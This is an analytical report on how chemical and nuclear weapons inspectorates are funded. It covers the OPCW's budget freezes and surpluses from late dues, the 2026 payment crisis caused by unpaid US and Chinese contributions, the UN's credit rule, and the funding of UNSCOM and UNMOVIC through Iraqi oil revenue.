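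The number of industry inspections, which check that commercial chemical plants are not being used to make weapons, did not fall during the freeze. Members approved 241 for both 2018 and 2019, and the secretariat planned 241 for 2020. In an earlier funding shortage, in 2001, the OPCW cut inspections, completing only 200 of the 293 it had planned, and stopped hiring, according to the Government Accountability Office.

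By 2020 the budget freeze was affecting staffing. The UN commission that sets international salaries had raised pay in The Hague, and the OPCW's budget did not cover the increase, so the secretariat stopped recruiting. It could start again only because travel cancelled during the pandemic had saved enough to cover the higher salaries. Inspectors carried out 82 industry inspections in 2020, and the secretariat expected about as many in 2021.

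The OPCW had 461 fixed-term posts in 2021, of which 215 were in verification and inspections. It kept the total at 461 for 2022 but moved two posts from those divisions to the rest of the organization. The secretariat also left out seven posts that it did not need for the smaller number of inspections it planned. Members regularly ask for "an adequate number of inspectors" in their budget decisions, but they do not say how many that is.

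### The vote of 2021

Fernando Arias, then the director-general, proposed ending the freeze in the budget for 2022 and 2023, the OPCW's first two-year budget. In the introduction to OPCW (2021), he argued that salaries, rent, utilities and computer systems cost more every year, so a flat budget left less money for inspections and training. He also pointed out that the IAEA, whose mandate is very similar, already allowed for inflation.

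A third reason was that the OPCW no longer had surpluses from previous budgets, which it had used in several earlier years to pay for equipment and some running costs. For 2019 it had a deficit of €1.2 million because members had not paid on time. Arias had also come to see relying on surpluses for necessary costs as harmful, writing that it "essentially mortgages an organisation's future".

The Advisory Body agreed that members should first decide what they wanted the OPCW to do and then set the budget to match, instead of starting from a fixed sum. It also asked whether the secretariat had considered cutting low-priority activities. The secretariat replied that it had already found efficiencies over the years and that every programme had to justify its costs from zero.

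The conference adopted the budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to Quinn (2021), in *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)*. It got 89% of the votes for and against, more than the two thirds it needed. But the result is a poor measure of how many governments opposed higher dues. Some governments wanted separate votes on the programme and the budget, and several abstained from every vote at the conference because they thought members should decide by consensus.

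Arias told the conference that the new budget applied zero real growth only "in a limited degree". Dues rose by 1.9% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023, and the secretariat allowed for inflation of 1.3% and 1.5%. But euro-area consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2021 and 2023, while dues rose by about 4%, so dues lost roughly 9% of their purchasing power in the first two years of the new policy. That is more than half the loss the secretariat estimated for the previous eleven years.

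In September 2022 the secretariat asked for another €1.18 million to run the organization in 2023, including €150,000 for inspectors' travel (OPCW, 2022). It proposed to take the money from the 2020 surplus so that dues would not change. The OPCW was again using a surplus in the way Arias had warned against less than a year earlier. Britain supported the proposal while calling for continued "budgetary restraint" (Roper, 2022).

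Members then agreed to a much larger increase. Dues rose by 7% in 2024 and by about 7% again in 2025. In OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the secretariat described the increase as making up for more than a decade of lost purchasing power. It probably made up for less than that. Dues were about 19% higher in 2025 than in 2021, but euro-area prices had risen by about the same proportion, so dues had caught up with inflation since 2021 without recovering the purchasing power lost during the freeze.

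### How late dues become a "cash surplus"

The surpluses that Arias wanted to stop relying on came mostly from members who paid late. For example, members had paid 96.1% of their 2023 dues by the end of that year, and some of the rest arrived in 2024. In the accounts for 2024, which Arias signed in May 2025, the secretariat calculated a final surplus for 2023 of €3.4 million, most of it from these late payments. The conference decided how to use the surplus in November 2025, and the OPCW will spend part of it in 2027, four years after members owed the money.

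A surplus goes back to the members unless the conference decides otherwise, so to keep one, the secretariat has to propose a use for it and win members' approval. The table shows how members used some recent surpluses, or how the secretariat proposed to use them.

| Budget year | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Deficit of €1.2 million | Covered from the 2020 surplus |
| 2020 | Surplus of €4.5 million | €1.2 million for the 2019 deficit, €1.2 million for running costs in 2023, €2.1 million for security, laboratories and equipment |
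| 2022 | Surplus of €6.9 million | €3.0 million for security at headquarters, €2.4 million for laboratories and equipment, €1.5 million to reduce dues in 2025 |
| 2023 | Surplus of €3.4 million | €1.8 million for security, €1.2 million for the 2026 and 2027 budgets, €0.4 million for Syria |

Much of the money went to security because demonstrators broke into the headquarters in December 2021. The secretariat estimated that the remaining work, including a new fence and guardhouse, would cost €6 million and asked the Netherlands, as host country, to pay half (OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Seventh Session of the Advisory Body* (2024)). The building probably needed the work, but members had originally approved most of the money for that year's programmes, including inspections.

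A surplus can come from cancelled work as well as late dues. Roper told the Executive Council that the 2020 surplus came mainly from late contributions, whereas the secretariat attributed the €3.3 million left after covering the 2019 deficit to travel cancelled because of the pandemic. Both explanations may be right, since the cancelled trips reduced spending and late dues then arrived to pay for work that had not taken place.

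Precautions against late payment can also produce surpluses. The OPCW spent only 91.9% of its regular budget in 2024. The secretariat attributed this to lower inflation and more efficient inspections, but it had also held back 10% of most non-staff budgets, a kind of margin it kept partly in case dues came late. Some of the underspending therefore came from caution about late payment, though a finance ministry might take it as a sign that the budget was too large.

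In 2024 and 2025 the secretariat replaced the term "cash surplus" with "LMR", for late payments, miscellaneous income and released commitments (money set aside for purchases but no longer needed), because "surplus" could mislead people about where the money came from. Russia objected. In *Выступление постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО В.Е.Тарабрина на 110-й сессии*, Tarabrin (2025) told the Executive Council that the new term appears in neither the OPCW's financial regulations nor those of the UN system. He also complained that recent draft budgets no longer described the redirection of surpluses as an exception. The wording matters because governments may expect to get a "surplus" back but be more willing to let the OPCW keep "late payments". In the decision they adopted the month after his speech, members kept the new term but approved the redirection "exceptionally".

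### The budget for 2026 and 2027

Members returned to zero nominal growth for dues in 2026. The budget they adopted in November 2025 totals €82.9 million, and OPCW (2025) lists its funding sources.

| Source of money for 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Dues | 80.02 |
| 2023 surplus, for security | 1.75 |
| 2023 surplus, for Syria | 0.44 |
| 2023 surplus, for the regular budget | 0.40 |
| Charges for verifying the destruction of chemical weapons | 0.25 |
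| Interest and other income | 0.08 |
| Total | 82.94 |

Excluding the special funds for security and Syria, the OPCW has €80.7 million for its regular programmes in 2026, down from €82.1 million in 2025. Although dues were frozen, the programmes' budget therefore fell by 1.7%, before inflation. It will rise to €82.0 million in 2027. This requires €80.9 million in dues, slightly more than in 2026, but members expect the 2024 surplus to cover the difference. If they approve that use, late payments from 2024 will help keep dues frozen in 2027.

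Verification and inspections receive €33.2 million of the 2026 budget. That is 9.7% more than in 2022, while the rest of the regular budget, which includes administration, security and training for member states, has grown by 18%. Their share has fallen from 43% to 41%. This is partly because weapons destruction has ended, so inspectors no longer have to monitor destruction plants in the United States.

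Industry inspections have not returned to their pre-pandemic level of 241 a year. In 2021 members approved 180 for 2022 and 200 for 2023, and expected to return to 241 in 2024. The plan for 2025 was again 200, and inspectors had completed 154 of them by early October. Members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which puts the planned return three years later than they had expected. The pandemic caused the original fall, but it cannot explain a plan for 210 inspections in 2026.

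The decision also calls on 32 states to pay their arrears or agree a payment plan. These are probably only the states with old debts, since the equivalent figure in 2021 was 26, the number of states that had then lost their votes. Most of the states with large arrears have not asked for a payment plan, and some that agreed one have not kept to it. These debts had little to do with the OPCW's immediate cash shortage, which the secretariat blamed on delays by "major contributors".

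In early October 2025 the secretariat took €3.0 million from the working capital fund, and it expected to need the remaining €5.2 million before the end of the month (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025)). Director-General Arias warned that if delays in members' payments continued into mid-October, the OPCW would have to cut back inspections and training to meet its compulsory payments in November. The following month members set the fund's target for the next two years at €8 million to €9 million, which is the same as in 2021 and enough for five or six weeks of spending.

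### Support for the freeze, and requests for more inspections

The OPCW's two largest contributors both wanted dues to stay flat. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the United States backed zero nominal growth with a focus on the OPCW's "core mission". It also said it would not support any future budget that asked the director-general to consider gender balance in appointments. The month before, in its *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*, China had praised zero nominal growth as an important principle that the secretariat should keep to in future. It added that, as the second-largest contributor, it had always supported adequate funding for the OPCW.

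India made the most detailed case for more inspections. In October 2025, it argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections in 2026 without raising dues, which it described as restoring the earlier level. In November, it asked the secretariat to ensure 241 inspections in 2027, using the 2024 surplus if money ran short, and to look for savings in administration (India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025)).

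The falling share of the budget spent on verification and the underspending in 2024 give India's argument some support. However, the cost of 31 more inspections is hard to judge from outside. The secretariat has told the Advisory Body that costs do not rise in proportion to the number of inspections, because a team can sometimes visit several plants on one trip. Inspections also take a lot of staff time, so the OPCW would need enough inspectors as well as money for flights.

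The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the return to 241 inspections in 2027 and called for adequate resources for verification "on an ongoing basis". Neither India nor Britain proposed raising dues to pay for more inspections, and India praised the secretariat for keeping within zero nominal growth. Arias told members more bluntly in October that they could not expect the secretariat to meet growing demands "without budgetary implications".

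Russia opposed the draft for a different reason. Its representative told the Executive Council that Russia could not support a budget that paid for identifying users of chemical weapons, because it considers that work contrary to the treaty. China also had concerns about accountability work, but joined the consensus because it thought votes on the budget harmed the organization. As at the IAEA in the 1980s, a flat budget can suit governments with different aims, including some that may want to limit particular investigations without winning a vote against them.

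### Syria and voluntary money

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an agreement between the United States and Russia. The OPCW then had to verify and help eliminate more than 1,000 tonnes of declared chemicals during a civil war. By early November it had only enough money for the mission to last until the end of that month, according to a Reuters report published by Firstpost, *OPCW has only one month's worth of money for Syrian nuclear disarmament* (2013; "nuclear" is an error in the headline). The OPCW had raised about €10 million, but its trust fund for Syria had held only €4 million on 25 October.

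The regular budget was meant to cover most staff costs, and donations had to cover much of the rest. The United States was the largest donor, followed by smaller contributions from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Several governments provided aircraft or armoured vehicles. An adviser to the director-general expected no financial crisis because members were determined to finish the work. This was a reasonable expectation, since the agreement had averted American missile strikes and both Washington and Moscow wanted it to succeed.

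The OPCW again needed more money after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Inspectors had long believed that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the new authorities were willing to help them find what it had left out. Samples taken in April 2025 showed traces of nerve agents, and in August a team visited four sites that Syria had never declared. But Syria could not afford to destroy what inspectors might find, and the inspectors needed mine clearance, security and vehicles before they could enter some sites.

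Syria's foreign minister asked members for help in March 2025. Seven months later, Arias told the Executive Council that "not enough has happened". He contrasted this with 2013, when governments and the United Nations had provided money and people even before operations began. Overall voluntary contributions to the OPCW had risen by 21% in 2024, to €13.2 million. Its trust fund for assistance to Ukraine, which does not pay for inspectors in Syria, had received €6.5 million and spent less than half of it.

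In November 2025 members created a Special Fund for the Syria Mission with €438,498 from the 2023 surplus. South Korea's delegation welcomed the fund in *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) as a sign of collective commitment. That is only about 4% of what the OPCW raised within weeks in 2013, and roughly half a per cent of its 2026 budget. But the fund can keep unspent money from one year to the next, which the regular budget usually cannot, and donors do not choose what the money is for.

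Members set limits on the fund when they agreed to it. Voluntary contributions remain the main source of money for Syria "insofar as sustainable", and the fund sets no precedent for other missions. China had concerns about creating it. Russia wanted it to close after two years unless members renewed it, but the adopted text lets it run until the conference decides to end it. Members left the question of whether dues should pay for more of the work to their 2026 budget review.

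## The payment crisis of 2026

The OPCW and the IAEA both began 2026 with budgets frozen in cash terms, so they had little room to absorb a late payment. The United States and China, which together owe more than 40% of each organization's dues, were then slow to pay. In November the head of the OPCW ordered it to halt operations.

### Why both organizations expected to run short in August

In June the IAEA had enough cash to last until mid-August. In July the OPCW's Advisory Body predicted that the secretariat might have to start cancelling or postponing work around mid-August.

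The coincidence results from the size of the two largest payers' shares. The United States and China owe the OPCW €33.8 million for 2026. If every other member had paid in full in January, the €46.2 million from those members would have covered a budget of €82.9 million until about 20 July. The working capital fund would have added five or six weeks. Many smaller payers are late too, so mid-August was a reasonable forecast.

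The IAEA's position was similar. Carlson and Tilemann put the American and Chinese share of its budget at 45%, which is about €199 million of the €442.1 million for 2026. (Their own figure of roughly $250 million is somewhat higher and may include other payments.) The remaining 55% would also have run out around 20 July. By 1 March the State Department had paid the IAEA $38.0 million, enough for nearly another month, again until mid-August. The match is partly luck, since other members also pay late and the agency has some reserves, but the two missing payments are enough to explain the shortage.

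The crisis could have happened without any state refusing to pay. China usually pays late in the year, and the United States has deferred most of its IAEA dues since the 1980s, so it was impossible to tell from the summer warnings whether the missing money was late or withheld.

### The OPCW from July to December

The Advisory Body called the OPCW's finances "precarious" in July and said that having to cancel or postpone routine work, such as inspections and verification missions, would be an "unprecedented circumstance". The OPCW had already cut inspections during a shortage of funds in 2001, so the advisers may have meant that the cause or scale would be unprecedented.

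In late September, Koblentz and 18 other experts quoted these warnings in a letter to Secretary of State Rubio, which Erath (2026) published in *Time To Fund the OPCW*. They put the unpaid American dues for 2026 at $17 million and pointed out that the United States had voted for the budget. They thought the OPCW might already have started to cut back its work but did not know whether it had.

In October The Washington Post reported that the United States had paid about a fifth of its dues, which would leave about €14 million of its €17.6 million bill unpaid. The experts' figure of $17 million is roughly consistent with this, since it converts to about €15.5 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in November.

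When the American fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, most of the State Department's OPCW bill was still unpaid. A year earlier, the department had planned to pay its whole bill before the fiscal year ended.

Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who succeeded Arias as director-general, emailed the staff on Friday 20 November. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) quotes the email as saying that the problem had become "particularly acute" in recent weeks. She blamed the "largest payer", which had not paid its dues in full. The following Monday, she told member states that about €20 million, nearly a quarter of the budget, was missing, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). If The Washington Post was right and no more American money had arrived, the United States accounted for about 70% of the gap and other members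 for the remaining €6 million or so.

Reports of the speech give two dates for the halt in operations. Dallafior had ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December, to take stock and review the plans for 2027. But the headline of Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) gives 1 January as the date when operations might stop. Dallafior was probably describing a December pause that would become a longer suspension in the new year if the money did not come. The purpose was to ensure that the OPCW could still meet its financial obligations, including salaries.

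The order froze only part of the organization's work, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Presumably the paused "operations" are inspections, missions and training abroad, and headquarters staff will carry on.

Members had approved 210 industry inspections for 2026. Spread evenly, that is 17 or 18 a month, though December may have fewer because it is a short working month. The December pause alone would remove less than a tenth of the year's inspections. The loss would be larger if the secretariat had been cutting back since August, or if the pause continues. Members expected 241 inspections in 2027, so each month of the pause in that year would remove about 20. American money that arrived in the new year would not restore the December inspections, because most of it would become a surplus for 2026.

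The risk in Syria is more serious than the gap in the record left by a postponed visit to a chemical plant, because postponing destruction leaves usable weapons in storage in a country still recovering from a civil war. In May, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons from the Assad era, and in August they began supervising the weapons' destruction. By late September Syria had destroyed just over half, and Syrian teams and OPCW inspectors were still searching for more. Dallafior visited Damascus in mid-October, according to Koblentz. Five weeks later, Deutsch reported that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction work. If Syria went ahead without inspectors, nobody could confirm what it had destroyed.

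Some governments gave money for Syria while the regular budget was running out. Denmark contributed more than €800,000, according to Alsaidi's (2026) article for the Syrian state news agency, *Denmark contributes over €800,000 to OPCW missions in Syria*. Spain added €300,000 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). Together, these contributions equal about 5% of the missing €20 million. The money is for the Syria missions, so the OPCW cannot simply spend it on industry inspections or headquarters salaries. It could keep the Syria work going only if the regular budget continued to pay the inspectors.

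The OPCW may also get new work during the payment crisis. The experts' letter cites almost 14,000 reported incidents of Russian chemical use in Ukraine since 2022 and predicts new missions involving Sudan and the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand.

The members could do little to close the gap themselves. They could postpone credits or let the secretariat use up its reserve, but even a full reserve of €8 million to €9 million would cover less than half of the missing sum. They could also have lent or given money to cover the American share, though that would have made it easier for the United States not to pay. By 5 December there was no news of an American payment large enough to end the pause. The debt was far too small for the United States to lose its vote.

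### The IAEA after Grossi's warning

On 8 June Grossi told the Board of Governors that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Those obligations include salaries and contracts as well as the inspections that safeguards agreements require. His warning was more serious than the complaints about erosion that directors general had made for decades. Under zero real growth, the agency could postpone buying cameras and still carry out its inspections, but without cash it cannot pay its inspectors.

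The agency kept operating past mid-August, so either some dues arrived or it slowed its spending. Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing when the General Conference met in September, and they described safeguards, safety and security work as at risk, not as having stopped. In October Stricker reported that the United States was still limiting funding for two verification agencies, presumably the IAEA and the OPCW.

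The evidence of harm to inspections is therefore weaker at the IAEA than at the OPCW, where the director-general has ordered a pause. The IAEA's managers would probably protect inspections for as long as possible, because the agency has a legal duty to carry them out. Recruitment, equipment and travel for other programmes are easier to delay. If the managers delayed such spending in 2026, the effects on inspections would appear only later, as they did when laboratories and cameras were neglected in earlier decades.

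### Chinese dues

China, unlike the United States, normally pays in full, though late. At the test-ban commission, for instance, it paid the last of its 2025 dues in the second half of December. The OPCW's figures for November suggest that China had paid most of its 2026 dues there too. If the United States still owed about €14 million of the unpaid €20 million, China owed at most about €6 million of its €16.2 million bill.

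China's late payments have become more disruptive to the IAEA as China's share of the budget has grown. In 2024 China owed €62.1 million, enough to fund the regular budget for seven to eight weeks. If the United States owes 25% of the budget and the two countries together owe 45%, China now owes about 20%, or €88 million, which would fund more than ten weeks. The agency therefore has to cover a gap almost three weeks longer, even if China pays on the same date as before.

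China's autumn payment would be easier to manage if the United States paid in January. When China pays in the autumn and the United States pays in the autumn or not at all, an organization has to get through the summer on a little over half its income. Carlson and Tilemann say that both countries have increasingly failed to pay on time, so China's larger share may be only part of the problem.

In May, China owed $429 million on the United Nations regular budget. That was roughly three fifths of a year's dues at its 20% share, so China had probably paid an instalment or received credits.

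### Reported and inferred motives

The American government's stated reason for withholding money from the United Nations, to win reforms there, does not explain the unpaid OPCW dues. The administration had requested full funding for the OPCW, and American delegates got the flat budget they wanted in 2025.

Erath, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests another motive, that the OPCW "appears to have been caught in general skepticism about international organizations". This is an inference, and Erath's centre was campaigning for payment, but it is plausible given how slowly the State Department released money for dues in general in 2026.

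The partial payment fits this explanation better than it fits a deliberate attempt to pressure the OPCW. A government seeking concessions would normally name them, and would have little reason to pay a fifth of the bill first. But the payment could also mean that officials disagree about the OPCW, or that the department is rationing money among organizations it supports.

China has publicly blamed the United Nations' troubles on the American debt, but that does not explain its own late payments. China has paid late for long enough that the reason may be habit or its own budget calendar. GZERO Media quotes the view that both countries are seeking influence. This is also an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker for China, which usually pays everything it owes. Late payment could still give Beijing some influence, since a secretariat waiting for ten weeks' worth of income has a reason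 not to offend the government that owes it.

### The United Nations rule on unspent money

The United Nations faced the same shortage on a larger scale, and its own rules made it worse. UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025) reports that members owed $760 million at the end of 2024 and still had not paid most of it a year later. By 1 December 2025 they also owed $877 million in dues for 2025, almost a quarter of the regular budget.

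The old rule credited members with any unspent part of the approved budget, including money that had never arrived. At the end of 2025, the rule required nearly $300 million in credits for 2026, according to Reuters, or close to 10% of the planned budget. The United States, whose share of the regular budget is 22%, would have received about $66 million of these credits although it was the largest debtor. Reuters' *UN aims to fix budget rule cutting cash availability amid crisis* (2025) quotes Tatiana Valovaya, who heads the UN office in Geneva, calling the rule "bizarre".

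The loss grows if the old rule is applied every year. For example, an organization might have a budget of 100 a year and no reserve, with one member that owes 22% and never pays and others that always pay their bills in full. In the first year it collects and spends 78. It then treats the unpaid 22 as unspent money and deducts it from the next year's bills, which total only 78. The paying members owe 78% of that, so the organization can spend only about 61 in the second year.

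| Year | Spending if members get credit for dues that never arrived | Spending if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 |
| 2 | 61 | 78 |
| 3 | 47 | 78 |
| 4 | 37 | 78 |

The actual decline was slower, because the United States pays part of its dues and the United Nations has reserves to draw on. But the table shows that a single debtor could, in principle, shrink the organization by more than a fifth every year even if every other member paid. Early in 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and blamed the rule as well as the unpaid dues, according to Reuters' *Guterres warns UN faces ‘imminent financial collapse’*.

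Observers told Reuters that the old rule made sense when countries paid punctually and in full. Unspent money was then left over, and returning it prevented the secretariat from building up funds that members had not voted for. The rule also benefited governments that paid on time, whose bills in the table fall from 78 to 37 in four years. This may help explain why reformers had failed for years to change it.

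In December 2025 Guterres asked members to suspend the credits until the United Nations had enough cash. "It is difficult to give back money because we didn't receive it," he told the General Assembly's budget committee, according to UN News. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly revised the financial regulations, a change the Congressional Research Service describes as a measure to temporarily ease cash shortages in the regular and peacekeeping budgets.

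The change helps because members' bills are no longer reduced by money the United Nations never had, but it does not make anyone pay those bills. If a $300 million credit disappears, members' bills rise by the same amount, and the United States and China owe 42% of the increase. If neither pays promptly, the United Nations collects at most $174 million of it, enough to cover about 18 days of a $3.45 billion budget.

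Within days of the vote, officials said the United Nations could still run out of money by the end of August, as Louis (2026) reported in *UN risks going broke by August end*. RIA Novosti's *ООН без взносов США и Китая в сентябре ждет кризис* (2026) reported another forecast, that a crisis would come in September without American and Chinese dues, and that even with them the money would run out at the end of the year. Only 117 of the 193 members had then paid in full, according to Vedomosti's *В ООН сообщили о дефиците средств из-за неполных взносов стран-членов* (2026).

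The United States plans to pay $725 million, according to a document sent to Congress and reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The payment would improve the organization's cash position much more than the new rule would. If all of it went to the regular budget, it would cover about two and a half months of spending.

The Assembly's decision does not apply to the IAEA or the OPCW, which have their own financial regulations. They would have gained little from it, because they already return only money they have received. Their shortage in 2026 came from the unpaid dues themselves.

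## Inspections paid for without annual dues

The UN inspectors who worked in Iraq from 1991 received no dues. They were funded first by frozen Iraqi assets and government donations, and later by a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, so no government could weaken them by paying its UN dues late. At the OPCW, states that possess chemical weapons reimburse the cost of verifying their destruction. At the IAEA, a private foundation and a few governments paid in advance for a reserve of nuclear fuel.

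### Frozen assets and borrowed aircraft

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In *Security Council resolution 699 (1991)*, the Council made Iraq liable for the full cost and, in the meantime, encouraged other governments to help with money, staff and equipment.

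The UN Security Council expected Iraqi oil to pay for the inspections. Sanctions barred Iraq from exporting oil, but in 1991 the Council offered to allow limited sales if the buyers paid into an account run by the secretary-general. Iraq refused, so in October 1992 the Council ordered governments holding proceeds from earlier Iraqi oil sales to pay them into the account. The Council's *Resolution 778 (1992)* (1992) lists the inspectors' full costs among the uses of the money. These governments would be repaid once Iraq sold oil.

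The United Nations' *Iraqi oil revenues to be transferred* put the frozen assets at between $500 million and $1 billion, but only a small part reached the inspectors. By the end of 1993 they had received $56.1 million from all sources, according to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). Of this, $46.6 million came through the account, $4.9 million from direct gifts and $4.5 million from loans. That December they had about $1 million left, enough to last until mid-January.

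A contract to remove irradiated uranium from Iraq had made the shortage worse. It cost $24.6 million, and all new money had to go toward it first, according to the United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). Governments that wanted to pay for inspections therefore had to cover the contract first.

Cash paid for only about a third of the Special Commission's operation in Iraq, and governments provided the rest in kind, according to the United Nations' *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). The commission spent $100 million in cash from 1991 to 1995, so the operation probably cost around $60 million a year in total. At the end of 1993, 85 of its 135 staff were on loan from governments, for three to twelve months at a time. Germany supplied all the aircraft that carried inspectors into and around Iraq. It valued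 this help at close to $30 million by the end of 1993 and expected to get $17.5 million of it back.

Governments could withdraw the aircraft they lent. Germany announced that from January 1996 it would cut its contribution from two transport planes to one and from three helicopters to two. The commission had said that its monitoring system could not work without the helicopters. In December 1995 it invited members of the German parliament to Iraq to review the air support and its future. Iraq, while under inspection itself, interfered with a donor's decision about how much to give by refusing to admit them as part of a commission mission, and the visit did not take place.

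Borrowed staff also made it easier to question the commission's independence. In March 1994 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, accused the commission of acting "directly under the influence of one Member State", according to the United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994). Iraq was hiding weapons programmes at the time, so it had reason to discredit the inspectors. But in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

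In the same report, the commission asked for "adequate and continuous financing free of Iraqi control". The money did not come in time to avoid another crisis. By the end of 1995 the commission had almost exhausted the frozen assets, and its chairman toured six Gulf capitals to ask for political and financial support. By October 1996 it had received no new cash for more than six months. It would have to start closing down in January unless Iraq began selling oil by the end of the year, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

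Iraq began exporting oil in December 1996 under an agreement it had reached with the UN in May, and the first money arrived in January 1997. The inspectors had depended on the goodwill of a few governments for almost six years, and now had funding because Iraq had decided to sell oil.

### A fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue

Under the new arrangement, the oil-for-food programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN account and the Security Council decided how the UN would divide the money. From December 2000, 72% went on food, medicine and other goods for Iraqis, 25% on compensation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and 2.2% on the UN's administrative costs. The inspectors received 0.751%, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006). The oil money first funded UNSCOM, which the Council replaced in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission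 (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's share.

Iraq's state oil company chose the buyers and signed the contracts, while UN overseers reviewed the prices. The secretary-general ran the account, but only the Council could change the shares or release money that the inspectors did not need. Iraq could cut off the inspectors' income only by halting its oil exports, and it would have lost about $96 worth of civilian goods for every dollar it withheld from them. The Council also had to renew the programme about every six months, so any permanent member could have ended it with a veto, but that would also have ended the relief for Iraqi civilians.

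The inspectors' income therefore no longer depended on anyone's willingness to pay for inspections, or on how much work the inspectors had. The table applies the 0.751% share to the auditors' figures for oil sales.

| Period | Oil sold ($ billion) | Inspectors' share ($ million) | Were inspectors in Iraq? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | 4.3 | 32 | Yes |
| About 1998 | 5.1 | 38 | Until December |
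| About 1999 | 11.3 | 85 | No |
| About 2000 | 17.9 | 134 | No |
| About 2001 | 11.0 | 83 | No |
| About 2002 | 10.2 | 77 | From late November |
| Early 2003 | 4.4 | 33 | Until March |
| Total | 64.2 | 482 | |

Actual income was slightly lower, at least in the early years. By 1 December 2000 the inspectors' account had received $268.8 million, or 0.72% of the proceeds up to then, according to the United Nations.

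The account received the most money in the years when Iraq was keeping inspectors out. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNMOVIC did not start inspecting until November 2002. In one year, around 2000, the inspectors' share was more than five times UNSCOM's typical annual cash spending. The share had grown because oil prices had risen and the Council had removed its limit on Iraqi sales, neither of which was related to the cost of inspections.

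UNMOVIC still gained from the steady income. It could employ its own staff as international civil servants instead of borrowing experts from governments, and train them for years before they were needed. Inspectors were at work within weeks of Iraq agreeing to readmit them in November 2002. A commission financed by emergency appeals would have struggled to keep a team ready for three years with nowhere to inspect.

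### What happened to the surplus

Iraq made its last oil shipment under the programme on 20 March 2003, as the American-led invasion began. In May the Council lifted civilian sanctions and ordered the UN to close the programme within six months. It kept a 5% levy on Iraqi oil for the victims of the Kuwait invasion but none for the inspectors, who had left Iraq, so UNMOVIC paid its costs from money it had already saved.

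The account held $345.9 million at the end of 2004, according to *Letter dated 20 June 2005 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2005). Kofi Annan proposed releasing $220.3 million. Of this, $200 million would go to the Development Fund for Iraq, which held money for the country's reconstruction, and $20.3 million would pay what Iraq owed the UN in dues and other charges. The Security Council approved the transfer on 24 June in a five-minute meeting, according to *Security Council Approves Transfer of $200 Million from ESCROW Account* (United Nations, 2005).

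Iraq's new government wanted more of the money back. Its ambassador complained that UNMOVIC was still spending $1 million a month although nobody had found the weapons it was looking for (The Washington Times, 2005). In November 2005 Iraq asked to use about $2.2 million and €226,000 of UNMOVIC's savings in the account to pay its arrears to the IAEA (Annan, 2005, *Letter dated 2 November 2005 from the Secretary-General*).

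The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007, and the UN's *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2008) covers the settlement of its account. Germany received $23.9 million for services it had provided to UNSCOM in the 1990s. Another $66 million went to the Development Fund, and $3.7 million went to the UN and its industrial development agency, mostly or entirely for Iraq's unpaid contributions. Including the 2005 transfer, about $290 million went back to Iraq or paid its bills elsewhere. That is roughly three fifths of the inspectors' share of the oil revenue, though the account had also earned interest.

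UNMOVIC survived for more than four years after its last inspection in Iraq, partly because the Council's members disagreed about what to do with it and partly because its savings meant that nobody had to vote to keep paying for it. The auditors had recommended a review of its mandate and again invited the Council to decide its future. This kind of income protects an inspectorate well from governments that want to cut off its funding, but governments may also take longer to close it when its work is finished.

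Iraq accepted the arrangement only because it had lost a war and faced sanctions that the Council could enforce. A government negotiating a treaty freely would probably not put its main export revenue into an account it did not control. The levy for inspectors also ended with the sanctions. It could have lasted longer, as the levy for Kuwait did, but only as long as the Council was willing to impose it.

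The other weakness was corruption. An independent inquiry reported in 2005 that Iraq had used its right to choose buyers and suppliers to collect illegal payments. The scandal concerned the oil and humanitarian contracts, not the inspectors' share, but it damaged the whole programme. Iraq's oil money also paid for the inquiry, which cost $38.4 million from 2004 to 2007, and Iraq's new government objected to this as well.

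### Repayment by states with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes the inspected state pay, but with its consent. Under Article IV, a state that has chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and to verify their storage and destruction. Article V applies the same rule to former weapons factories. The Executive Council can make exceptions. For example, if two states already check each other's destruction work, the Council can reduce the OPCW's checks, and all members then share the cost of the remaining checks through their dues.

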